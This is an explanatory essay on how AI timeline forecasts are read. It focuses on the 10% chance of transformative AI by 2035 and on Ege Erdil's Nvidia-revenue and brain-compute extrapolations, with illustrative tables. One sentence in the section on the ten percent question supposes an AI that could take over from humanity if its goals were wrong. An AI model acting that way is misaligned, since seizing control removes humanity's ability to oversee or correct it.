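# Longer AI timelines among forecasters, 2024 to 2026, and the chance they still give to arrival by 2035

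## What the forecasts predict and how to read them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Most of the debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody can measure that directly, so each forecaster picks a more exact test and attaches probabilities to dates. People who have spent hundreds of hours on the problem still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, three of them estimated when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI employee, gave even odds that it could do so within 4 years. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the same odds for 13 years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI gave them for 40 years.

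### The forecasters

Epoch AI collects data on what AI systems can do and on the chips and money that go into them. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked on forecasts there before leaving to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They expect AI to transform the economy, but told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that this would take decades.

Kokotajlo now belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by donations and grants. He and his colleague Eli Lifland usually give early dates, so their move to later ones in December 2025 is more interesting than a sceptic's would have been. Much of their evidence comes from METR, an independent body that tests AI systems. METR is best known for measuring time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Metaculus is a website that pools its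 users' predictions. Toby Ord is a philosopher and the author of *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that most people in this debate are far too sure of their dates, whether early or late.

### Why one date hides most of a forecast

Take an invented forecast for some milestone.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
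|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 35% |
| 2036–2040 | 20% | 55% |
| 2041–2045 | 12% | 67% |
| 2046–2050 | 8% | 75% |
| 2051–2075 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2075, or never | 10% | 100% |

The right-hand column gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date. The 10th percentile is the date when that chance reaches 10%, here the end of 2030. The 90th percentile is the end of 2075. The span between them is the 80% interval, and the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the true date lies outside it. The median, or 50th percentile, falls in late 2039 if the 20% for 2036 to 2040 is spread evenly over those years. The mode, or most likely period, is 2031 to 2035, though the forecaster gives it only a 25% chance.

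So the same person could truthfully answer "the early 2030s", "2039" or "some time between 2030 and 2075". Two people who quote different parts of the same curve will seem to disagree when they don't, and Ord suspects that much of the public argument over timelines is of this kind.

Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape, with a steep rise and a long tail, because the milestone can't arrive in the past but could be delayed indefinitely. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland forecast when AI would be able to take over a leading company's coding. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years before the median of mid-2032, and the 90th percentile was 2085, more than fifty years after the median.

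Ord examines a forecast by Kokotajlo for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probability peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who heard only "2030" would prepare for the next term and probably for no other outcome.

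*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast to be misread this way. It tells a detailed story in which AIs take over AI research from humans in 2027, and many readers took the title as a prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord worries that when a named year passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss the people who named it, even if they had said all along that arrival by then was unlikely.

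Some forecasters start with a curve from a mathematical model, then adjust it for whatever the model leaves out. The adjusted curve, called the all-things-considered forecast, represents what the forecaster believes. When the AI Futures Project updated its numbers in August 2026, Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, got from the model a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

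In the same update, the group clarified that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Before August, some members had been making that assumption and others had not thought much about it. A serious slowdown would therefore make the actual dates later than the forecast ones.

### Five milestones

The least demanding milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the formal definition used in the group's model, the AI is placed in the present-day company and runs on 5% of the company's computing power. Work would have to go as fast with the AI and no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI.

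Besides coding, research requires deciding which directions to pursue, choosing experiments and interpreting the results, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all AI research and development, with the research taste of a company whose researchers are all as good as its best one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

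Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in AI research and nearly every other kind of mental work. To meet the model's test, an AI given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using no more than half of the country's AI computing power.

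Erdil's main milestone is the full automation of remote work, without the allowance for the last 5%. AI must be able to do every job task that a person can do through a computer. When Patel asked for a date, Besiroglu replied that it depended on whether AI had to do most of these tasks or literally everything. Erdil said he meant literally everything, and his date was around 2045. The last few tasks could take years to automate if they are the hardest.

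The last milestone is economic growth above 5% a year, in the United States or possibly the world, for a couple of years in a row. Erdil proposed it in a March 2025 debate with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI. US growth has mostly run at 2 to 3% for decades, so a sustained 5% would be easy to notice. This is the only one of the five milestones that can't be reached in a laboratory, because firms have to adopt the technology and output has to rise in the national accounts.

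That order, from coding to growth, runs roughly from easiest to hardest, but forecasters dispute parts of it. The AI Futures Project expects AI to master AI research well before it masters office work in general. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubts that AI research is much easier to master, because a researcher's job is full of messy detail beyond writing code and interpreting experiments. If that is right, an SAR would not arrive long before the full automation of remote work, and could not speed it up much.

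The step from SAR to TED-AI is just as contentious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects an SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, since a company would use its automated researchers to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines deny this. They expect progress to be slowed by the need for things from outside the laboratory, such as data from other kinds of work. On their view, evidence that AI is speeding up AI research supports an early date for an SAR but has little bearing on TED-AI.

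Economic growth could pass 5% a year before AI can do every remote task, or years after. In the debate, Erdil and Barnett dated the two separately. Erdil put the full automation of remote work about 30 years away and growth above 5% about 35 years away. A month later he gave about 20 years for remote work, so it is safer to compare only dates given on the same occasion. Barnett's dates were much earlier, but he was only 70 to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would push growth above 30% a year, a higher threshold that Epoch often uses.

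A forecast date applies only to the milestone it was made for, even when the press describes forecasts of different milestones as forecasts of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

### How opinion moved

Late in 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before they answer. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that follows these forecasts closely, recounts that early dates then spread quickly through the field. In the second half of 2025, forecasters moved their dates back. On Metaculus, the predicted arrival of strong AGI went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. Among the named forecasters in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025. Everyone in that group who revised a forecast between January and April 2026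 moved it earlier, though the comparison stretches some people's definitions to make them fit. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in those months. By October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) had scored eighteen months of predictions and found that nearly all groups except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred. In November, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was running at about twice its historical rate, Lifland and colleagues said that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

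### The ten percent question

Ord quotes Helen Toner's observation that "long timelines" once meant no sign of human-level AI for at least thirty years, while many people known for long timelines now say ten or twenty. It is therefore useful to check whether each forecast gives at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035.

In the terms above, the answer is yes when the forecast's 10th percentile falls no later than the end of 2035 and its milestone is a fair stand-in for transformative AI. Ord's threshold is change on the scale of a civilisation. Examples include AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. TED-AI and the full automation of remote work come close to this threshold, but an Automated Coder does not, so a high chance of one by 2035 does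 not by itself make the answer yes.

The 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is a natural one for people who must plan. Ord treats the 80% interval, which begins at the 10th percentile, as a decent measure of the dates a forecaster finds credible. A forecaster can therefore fairly say that arrival by 2035 is outside the expected range only if they give it less than a 10% chance. Ord compares an official who picks a comfortable date from within the range to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

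Preparing for an event makes sense when its probability, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, exceeds the cost of preparing. At 10%, precautions are worth taking if they cost less than a tenth of that loss. For a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, many precautions would meet that test, and some of them, like training specialists or building an institution, take years to produce results.

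A forecast's median alone doesn't determine its chance of arrival by the end of 2035. If every row of the invented forecast is moved five years later, its median falls in late 2044, close to the date Erdil gave Patel, and its chance of arrival by the end of 2035 is exactly 10%. Another forecast with the same median could have a chance near zero if its probability is concentrated around the mid-2040s, or a quarter or more if its probability is spread widely.

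## Ege Erdil's forecast from AI revenue

In April 2025 Erdil gave even odds that remote work would be fully automated within about 20 years, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He knew that most people in AI expected it much sooner and that most people outside AI would find 20 years aggressive. His main argument is an extrapolation of how long Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, would take to earn as much as the world now pays people for work they could do from home. He got roughly the same date from a separate estimate of the computing power needed to match human workers.

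### Why revenue, and why Nvidia's

Erdil points out that a common argument for early dates already relies on extrapolating an unspecified quantity. The argument is that AI has improved enormously in five years, so there can't be much left to do. But "intelligence" and "impressiveness" have no units, and it is unclear how impressive a system must be before it can do a whole job. Labour's share of the US economy can be measured, but extending its trend implies a wait of a century or longer.

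Benchmarks don't help much either. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, noted that nobody had good benchmarks for remote work. He thought that even if they existed, AI at the time would score so low that a straight line through the scores might take centuries to reach the top. He wouldn't have trusted that projection, because benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines.

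Revenue at least measures something customers pay for. Nvidia is a public company, so it files quarterly accounts, and its customers include the AI labs, the big technology companies and most other buyers of data-centre chips.

Erdil also took revenue seriously because he had underestimated how fast it would grow. In the 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Cotra, he guessed that the leading labs might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By March 2025, in his debate with Barnett, he thought they would reach that level in 2028 or 2029. He called this probably the most informative development of the past year, more so than the new reasoning models' results in mathematics and programming.

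This is in some tension with *What AI can currently do is not the story*, which Erdil had written that same month and which warns against forecasting from present-day AI. Its best example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. For abilities that AI still lacks, Erdil preferred to reason from the human brain. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm with a search that used at most 10^45 computing operations. AI developers had so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. If the number of operations needed to find an equally good algorithm is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude in between, and developers' use grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is about 20%. He halved that to allow for errors in the model, then added that the true figure should be significantly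 higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The two essays can be reconciled. The revenue trend already reflects several new abilities, and extending it assumes that more will arrive at a similar rate. Erdil's probabilities of somewhat over 10% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045 are also consistent with one another. But the brain argument supports a substantial chance of early arrival, which readers who know only his 20-year median will miss.

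### The $20 trillion threshold

Erdil extrapolates AI revenue to the level at which AI would be doing all remote work, which he estimates from wages. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) went through every US occupation and found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely from home. These jobs pay better than the others, so they account for 46% of wages. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, so the wages for these jobs come to nearly 28% of GDP, or about $7.4 trillion a year.

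The United States produces around a quarter of the world's output, so the same calculation for the whole world gives $30 trillion. That is too high, since most countries have fewer jobs of this kind. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found lower shares in the poorer ones. Erdil cuts the total to $20 trillion, which seems reasonable, but the size of the cut is his judgement.

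### Three ways to extend the trend

Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, the last one reported before Erdil wrote. That is an annual rate of $157 billion, which would have to grow 127-fold, or almost exactly seven doublings, to reach $20 trillion.

If AI revenue keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, Erdil's forecast puts arrival 7 to 8 years away. He takes a ten-year timeline seriously because it requires only that the existing trend continue, with two to three years to spare.

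His second extrapolation is linear. Since early 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, Nvidia had been adding roughly $20 billion of annualised revenue every quarter. At that rate, the remaining $19.8 trillion would take almost 250 years. Erdil rejects this as clearly too pessimistic. He expects growth to speed up again once AI has automated much of the economy and can fund more chips, more factories and better technology. But he doubts that automated AI research alone could start this acceleration, so he expects it to come too late to bring his date forward much.

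Erdil finds a path between these two most plausible. Under straight-line growth, revenue rises by the same amount each year, so the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. In his path, the rate falls by about 30% per doubling.

He plots this path but does not write out the sum. The illustrative arithmetic below is not his. It assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling takes 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, or about 43% longer.

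| Doubling | Annual revenue reached | Years this doubling takes | Years since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0.3 trillion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | $0.6 trillion | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3rd | $1.3 trillion | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 4th | $2.5 trillion | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 5th | $5 trillion | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| 6th | $10 trillion | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| 7th | $20 trillion | 8.5 | 26.0 |

Without the slowdown, seven doublings take seven years. With it they take 26, and more than half of that goes on the last two.

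The total also scales with the length of the first doubling. Nvidia's revenue grew 114% in the financial year to January 2025, which corresponds to a doubling in 11 months. Revenue in the final quarter was only 78% higher than a year earlier, which corresponds to a doubling in a little over 14 months. The total is 24 years using the first figure and 31 using the second. To get 20 years, the first doubling would have to take about nine months.

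Another reading of "growth rates fall by 30%" does produce his median. If the yearly percentage falls by 30% with each doubling, from 100% to 70% to 49% and so on, the seven doublings take about 20 years. Erdil's text doesn't settle which reading he meant, and the two differ by about six years.

### Whether the exact slowdown matters

Erdil says the 30% affects the particular date but not the broader conclusion, since any slowdown at all would still put full automation decades away. Readers can check this in the next table, again illustrative, which gives the years needed to reach $20 trillion.

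| First doubling takes | No slowdown | 10% per doubling | 20% | 30% | 50% (straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| 9 months | 5 | 7 | 11 | 19 | 95 |
| 1 year | 7 | 10 | 15 | 26 | 127 |
| 15 months | 9 | 12 | 19 | 32 | 159 |

He is wrong about this. If the first doubling takes a year and growth slows by 10% with each doubling, the wait is ten years. If it slows by 20%, the wait is 15 years. The wait passes 20 years only when the slowdown is a little over 25% per doubling. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument but expects growth to slow gradually should have a median in the mid-to-late 2030s.

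So the forecast needs evidence for a fairly strong slowdown, and Erdil offers some. Very fast revenue growth usually slows as companies get bigger, and Nvidia's percentage growth had already been falling. The only precedent he works through is the internet. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies grew from under $1 billion a year in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. Then the dotcom boom ended and growth slowed tenfold. Revenue is still below $10 trillion, which he counts as at most two more doublings after adjusting for inflation, compared with ten in the 1990s.

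The figure for 2000 is less reliable than it looks. It is close to a well-known University of Texas estimate, from a study that the network-equipment maker Cisco commissioned, which put the "internet economy" at $830 billion in 2000, according to InternetNews' *Net Economy's Impact Under Scrutiny*. But that estimate covered only the United States, and its definition was very broad. ClickZ's *Net Economy Casts Wide Net* described it as a rough measure of the revenue created by companies and technologies using the net, and seven in ten of the jobs it covered were traditional ones outside information technology. A total like that can't safely be compared with internet companies' sales in 1990 or today.

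Even so, the slowdown in internet revenue growth was real and very large. In the Texas series, growth even seems to have been slowing before the crash had its full effect. Revenue rose 58% in 2000, from the $524 billion that Cisco's *Internet-Related Jobs Grow by 650,000 in 1999* (2000) reported for 1999, so it was no longer doubling every year.

The precedent is less useful for predicting how growth would slow. By Erdil's account, the internet doubled every year for a decade and then more or less stopped growing, rather than losing 30% of its growth rate at each doubling. If AI revenue similarly dropped from one doubling a year to one every ten years after three more doublings, the remaining four would take 40 years, for a total of 43. If the drop came after the seventh doubling, the total would be seven years. A forecast based on this precedent would have one peak around 2032 and another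 far beyond 2045, with rather little probability around Erdil's median.

Other comparisons suggest that 30% is, if anything, low. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an analysis of OpenAI's prospects that uses data from the investor ICONIQ. Among fast-growing software companies with revenue above $50 million, growth rates tended to drop by a third to a half with each doubling. Using those drops in the calculation above gives 32 to 127 years. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's finding that only seven US companies in fifty years had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade, and that the fastest took seven years.

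No company in any of these comparisons ever came near $20 trillion, so the comparisons, taken literally, imply that AI will never automate remote work, which Erdil doesn't believe. The AI Futures Project concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but thinks AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything. Erdil agrees that AI will eventually be an exception, but expects it to behave like an ordinary industry until it has automated much of the economy.

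His record on this point isn't encouraging, because he far underestimated the labs' revenue in 2023. In their debate, Barnett asked why, if he kept moving to earlier dates in response to news, he didn't move all the way at once. Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. A month later he cut his median for remote work from 30 years to 20. Growth has held up since then. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue for the quarter to July 2026 that was 106% higher than a year before, and You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at $105 billion a year.

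Some critics reject forecasting human-level AI from revenue at all. In the discussion under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, one commenter argues that you can't predict the distant future from a growth rate unless you can explain what causes the growth and why that cause will last. On this view, inferring that human-level AI is coming from revenue that only human-level AI could earn assumes the conclusion. Another commenter replies that AI becomes more like human-level AI as it becomes more useful, and that revenue tracks usefulness, so the objection weakens as revenue approaches the size of the economy. The reply is fair, but in April 2025 Nvidia's revenue was less than 1% of the way to Erdil's threshold. His forecast must therefore depend mostly on his explanation of why growth will slow and later recover, which can't be derived from the revenue curve.

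### Whether to compare chip sales with wages

Nvidia's revenue comes from companies buying equipment, so setting it equal to remote workers' wages assumes that nearly all the money now spent on those wages would end up with one chipmaker. Some of it would go to electricity, buildings and AI companies, and employers would have little reason to switch unless AI cost less than the people it replaced.

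Suppose, for illustration, that employers pay AI companies half of what they used to pay in wages, and that half of this goes to Nvidia. The threshold would then be $5 trillion, which is five doublings away instead of seven. With the full 30% slowdown, reaching it would take 11.5 years. The lower threshold shortens the forecast this much because it removes the last doublings, which are the slowest.

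Erdil's own numbers support this. He separately estimates, from computing power, that the world will be spending $10 trillion a year on data-centre computing at about the time AI work overtakes human work in importance, and he calls even that an enormous amount. His revenue argument requires Nvidia alone to take in twice as much. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* gets a threshold of about $6 trillion by dividing the value of the world's knowledge work by the ratio of AI's value to its price. The commenter got both inputs by asking an AI, so the figure is weak evidence, but it rests on the sound principle that customers usually pay less for a thing than it is worth to them.

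Falling prices make this worse. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If AI ends up doing an accountant's work for a hundredth of an accountant's salary, it could take over all remote work without its makers ever earning close to what the workers were paid. Customers may respond to lower prices by buying far more, and so far they have, but the extra sales may not make up for the lower prices.

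The comparison can also fail in the other direction, because revenue could arrive without automation. Patel suggested to Erdil and Besiroglu that if people were willing to pay $100 billion for an AI system, that was pretty good evidence of intelligence. Erdil answered that people pay trillions for oil, and nobody concludes that oil is about to transform the world economy. Besiroglu said that $500 billion in revenue at OpenAI would change his mind quite a lot, but $100 billion wouldn't. Their answer is reasonable, but it also counts against Erdil's threshold, since $20 trillion spent on chips wouldn't prove automation either without further evidence of what the chips are doing.

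Chip sales are especially prone to this problem because buyers order chips in the hope of future income. When Erdil wrote, he thought the AI industry was earning in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, several times less than Nvidia. He had a partial defence, because revenue per unit of AI computing power had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT appeared, which meant the industry's income had been growing in step with its stock of chips.

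An alternative is to extrapolate AI companies' own revenue, as the AI Futures Project did in December 2025. Its projection started from $20 billion a year, grew 4.1-fold annually, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It reached Erdil's $20 trillion about a year earlier. With his 30% slowdown at each doubling, reaching $20 trillion would take nearly 40 years, because AI companies start ten doublings away, while Nvidia starts seven away. Using AI companies' revenue instead of Nvidia's therefore makes the fast forecast earlier and the slow one later. The project gives revenue some weight but prefers to extrapolate what AI can do, partly because nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

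The high revenue threshold is probably the weakness in the argument that most affects the 30% chance Erdil gives to arrival within ten years. He treats arrival by 2035 as the case in which growth doesn't slow at all. With a threshold of $5 trillion, arrival would take a little over eight years under a 20% slowdown, and would miss 2035 by only eighteen months under his preferred 30% slowdown. By his own method, then, a 30% chance looks low. His reasons for not going higher have more to do with the work itself, and with his expectation that AI will become slower and more expensive to run as it takes on the parts of a job that people find easy.

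## Why Erdil and Besiroglu think much of human work is still out of reach

In their 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that AI still lacked several abilities that ordinary jobs require, and that each would take years to develop. Besiroglu was slightly more optimistic, and suggested moving Erdil's date of about 2045 for the full automation of remote work earlier by five years or 20%, which gives 2040 or 2041. Most forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025, and FutureSearch names Besiroglu as an exception.

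### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu starts by counting the major abilities AI had already gained, roughly one every three years. Between 2015 and 2020 it mastered complex games such as Go and Dota. Fluent language came next, and then abstract reasoning, with coding and perhaps mathematics. Over the same period, developers increased the computation in their largest training runs by a billionfold to ten-billionfold, so each ability came with about a thousandfold increase.

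He then tentatively suggests what might be missing: coherence over very long tasks, agency and autonomy, and full multimodal understanding, which means making sense of images, sound and text together as a person does. He doesn't say the list is complete.

He gave no date based on this count, but it can be extended in two ways. At one ability every three years, three more would arrive by 2034. At one per thousandfold increase in computation, three more would need another nine orders of magnitude. Besiroglu thinks computation can grow by three or four orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories absorb a sizeable share of the world's output. That would be enough for one more ability. Erdil's date of 2045 lies between these two readings, much as his revenue forecast lies between constant and straight-line growth.

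The count is a weak guide to the pace, because it has only three or four data points and no rule for what counts as one ability. Someone who listed speech and image generation separately would find faster progress, but probably also more missing abilities.

Patel objected that adding the missing abilities might take little computation. He cited Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks today's models are already small general intelligences and that developers are holding them back, for example by training them only on text or giving them only a few minutes' worth of context about a job. Turning a raw language model into ChatGPT took about 1% more computation. Training models to reason also took a small fraction of the total, so Patel asked why training them to use a computer should be different.

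Besiroglu answered that adding reasoning took few resources only because developers had already done the resource-intensive work. In 2015 they would have needed tens of thousands of chips, tens of trillions of words or word fragments to train on, and a way to make the model fast enough to be useful. He expected agency to look simple in hindsight too, perhaps in three or five years, after a lot of work that people would then forget.

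Patel replied that in 2015 there was nothing to build on, whereas now there are language models. Erdil pointed out that AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself Go and chess, had once looked like a foundation too. Researchers tried to apply its methods to mathematics and other fields, without much success. The example shows that an impressive method can stall, but by the time of the interview language models had already spread from conversation to programming and mathematics, while AlphaZero never had a comparable record outside games.

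### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Erdil said that the AI systems of early 2025 couldn't even book a flight properly. When Patel asked how much it would change his mind if they could by the end of 2026, Erdil said not much, because he already expected them to manage it by the end of 2025. Hardly anybody's job consists of booking flights, and even travel agents spend most of their time on other things, so automating the booking leaves the job in place and has little effect on the economy. Erdil thinks an important difference between him and people who predict earlier dates is that they believe jobs are much simpler than they are.

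Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil replied that, by that reasoning, everything people do in the world is just moving parts of their bodies, and that the hard part is putting the movements together.

This disagreement affects how much to conclude from METR's time horizons. Patel noted that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which would bring it to tasks of a month or a year by 2030. Erdil replied that METR has to choose compact tasks with clear scoring, such as repairing a model after someone has scrambled part of it. A person who can do that is probably a good researcher, because people also have many ordinary skills that nobody thinks to test, but an AI with the same score may lack those skills. METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.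 METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to what Erdil wants measured. It gives AI agents whole freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported that the best rate had reached 15.8% by July 2026.

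The same results count against Patel's extrapolation, because AI was no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. Task length predicts difficulty in coding but not across freelance work. This is also a problem for Besiroglu, because if the main obstacle were staying coherent over long tasks, AI should have done worst on the long projects.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six AI models 11 tasks that staff at Epoch, Erdil's former employer, do regularly. The models got about as much background as a new employee would and one attempt at each task. The best two scored 65% on average. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra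 at real work?*, later tested newer models and found that still none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A 65% score fits Erdil's prediction that AI will do much of the work without any job disappearing. His argument is strongest for full automation, the milestone he chose, because a single missing skill is enough to keep an occupation from being fully automated. It gives less reason to expect small economic effects, since an employer whose AI does two-thirds of the work may need fewer people.

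### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection has made the brain extremely good at perceiving and moving because animals have done both for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is recent, and people don't notice that they are bad at it because they can only compare themselves with each other.

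In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Erdil turns this into a forecasting rule. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain, and far more data, so where the brain still outperforms them, it must have better algorithms. Evolution will have produced those only for old skills that greatly affected survival and reproduction. People differ little in such skills, which makes the skills look easy. Erdil therefore suggests comparing how well a typical person and the best person do a task, given equal training. The larger the gap, the sooner AI should take over the task.

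By this rule he expected early automation of software engineering, digital art, novel writing, abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, and parts of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated last. But most of the work he expected to be automated early is remote, and all of the work he expected to be automated last is manual. The paradox supports a long wait for the automation of remote work only if office jobs also depend heavily on old skills.

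Erdil told Patel he thinks animals already have many of the abilities a good worker needs, including the pursuit of long-term goals, and that adding those abilities to present AI might be enough for general intelligence. Patel objected that no animal can do remote work. He said people stand apart because they can plan in unfamiliar surroundings, and that AI should gain this skill quickly because it is a recent one. Erdil replied that people mainly gained language and culture, which let them learn from others instead of only from experience. He thought that without this inherited knowledge, a person in a strange environment would do only slightly better than a lion.

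His answer is coherent, since AI has learned from nearly everything people have written and still does badly at things they never had to write down. But neither of them could say how much of an accountant's work depends on skills that people share with other animals.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested it, and that it seems true because of which problems researchers find interesting. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, and most that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. That leaves mostly tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the paradox look true. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that is hard for AI until deep learning produced a breakthrough around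 2012. Narayanan suspects that how hard a task is for AI depends more on feedback than on human evolution. A chess program gets immediate feedback on whether it has won, but there is no immediate way to check which of a million legal arguments are good.

Some evidence from 2026 supports each explanation. AI has advanced fastest on software whose results are easy to check, which fits Narayanan's explanation. AI's difficulty with designing experiments also fits his explanation better than Erdil's, whose rule seems to predict that AI would learn this skill early. But the Center for AI Safety found that AI still couldn't transcribe music, which a trained musician can do quickly and which is fairly easy to check. That looks more like a problem of perception, as Erdil would expect.

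### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil concludes from the paradox that AI able to do all remote work will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he estimates that they are only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of web research and report writing that OpenAI's Deep Research does. Agents also use a lot of computing power to reason before each action, and AI needs more examples than people do to learn something.

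To estimate a brain's computing power, he counts about 100 trillion connections between neurons, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation, a brain does between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second. He settles on 10^15, roughly the speed of an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

Erdil then estimates how much computing the world could afford in 20 years. If the price of computing keeps falling at its recent rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10^20 operations, and $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10^33. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so that comes to 10^26 operations a second. Eight billion brains at 10^15 operations a second each come to 8 × 10^24, somewhat less than a tenth as much. Since it is unclear whether AI will use computing power better or worse than a brain, he calls this a good default point at which to expect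 AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance.

The calculation assumes a 20-year wait, so it can only check his date. Predicting a date requires knowing how fast computing power will grow. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together do about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, about as many as 4 million human brains. Reaching 10^26 operations a second in 20 years would require computing power to grow 25,000-fold, doubling about every 16 months.

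The following table is an illustration, not Erdil's own. It assumes steady growth at that rate and shows roughly when the chips would match the brains of everyone, or of only 600 million remote workers. Erdil's estimate of $20 trillion in wages would come to about $33,000 for each of those workers.

| Operations per second in one brain | Chips match all 8 billion people | Chips match 600 million remote workers |
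|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 10^15 | 2040 | 2034 |
| 10^16 | 2044 | 2039 |

Erdil's premise concerns the people who do remote work now, so the right-hand column fits it better. With his own figure for the brain, the crossing comes in 2034, about ten years before his median. It would come earlier if computing power grew fastest at the start, as revenue does in his forecast, and later if AI used computing power less efficiently than brains do or if companies used many of the chips for training. The comparison is compatible with 2045 but gives no reason to prefer it to the mid-2030s.

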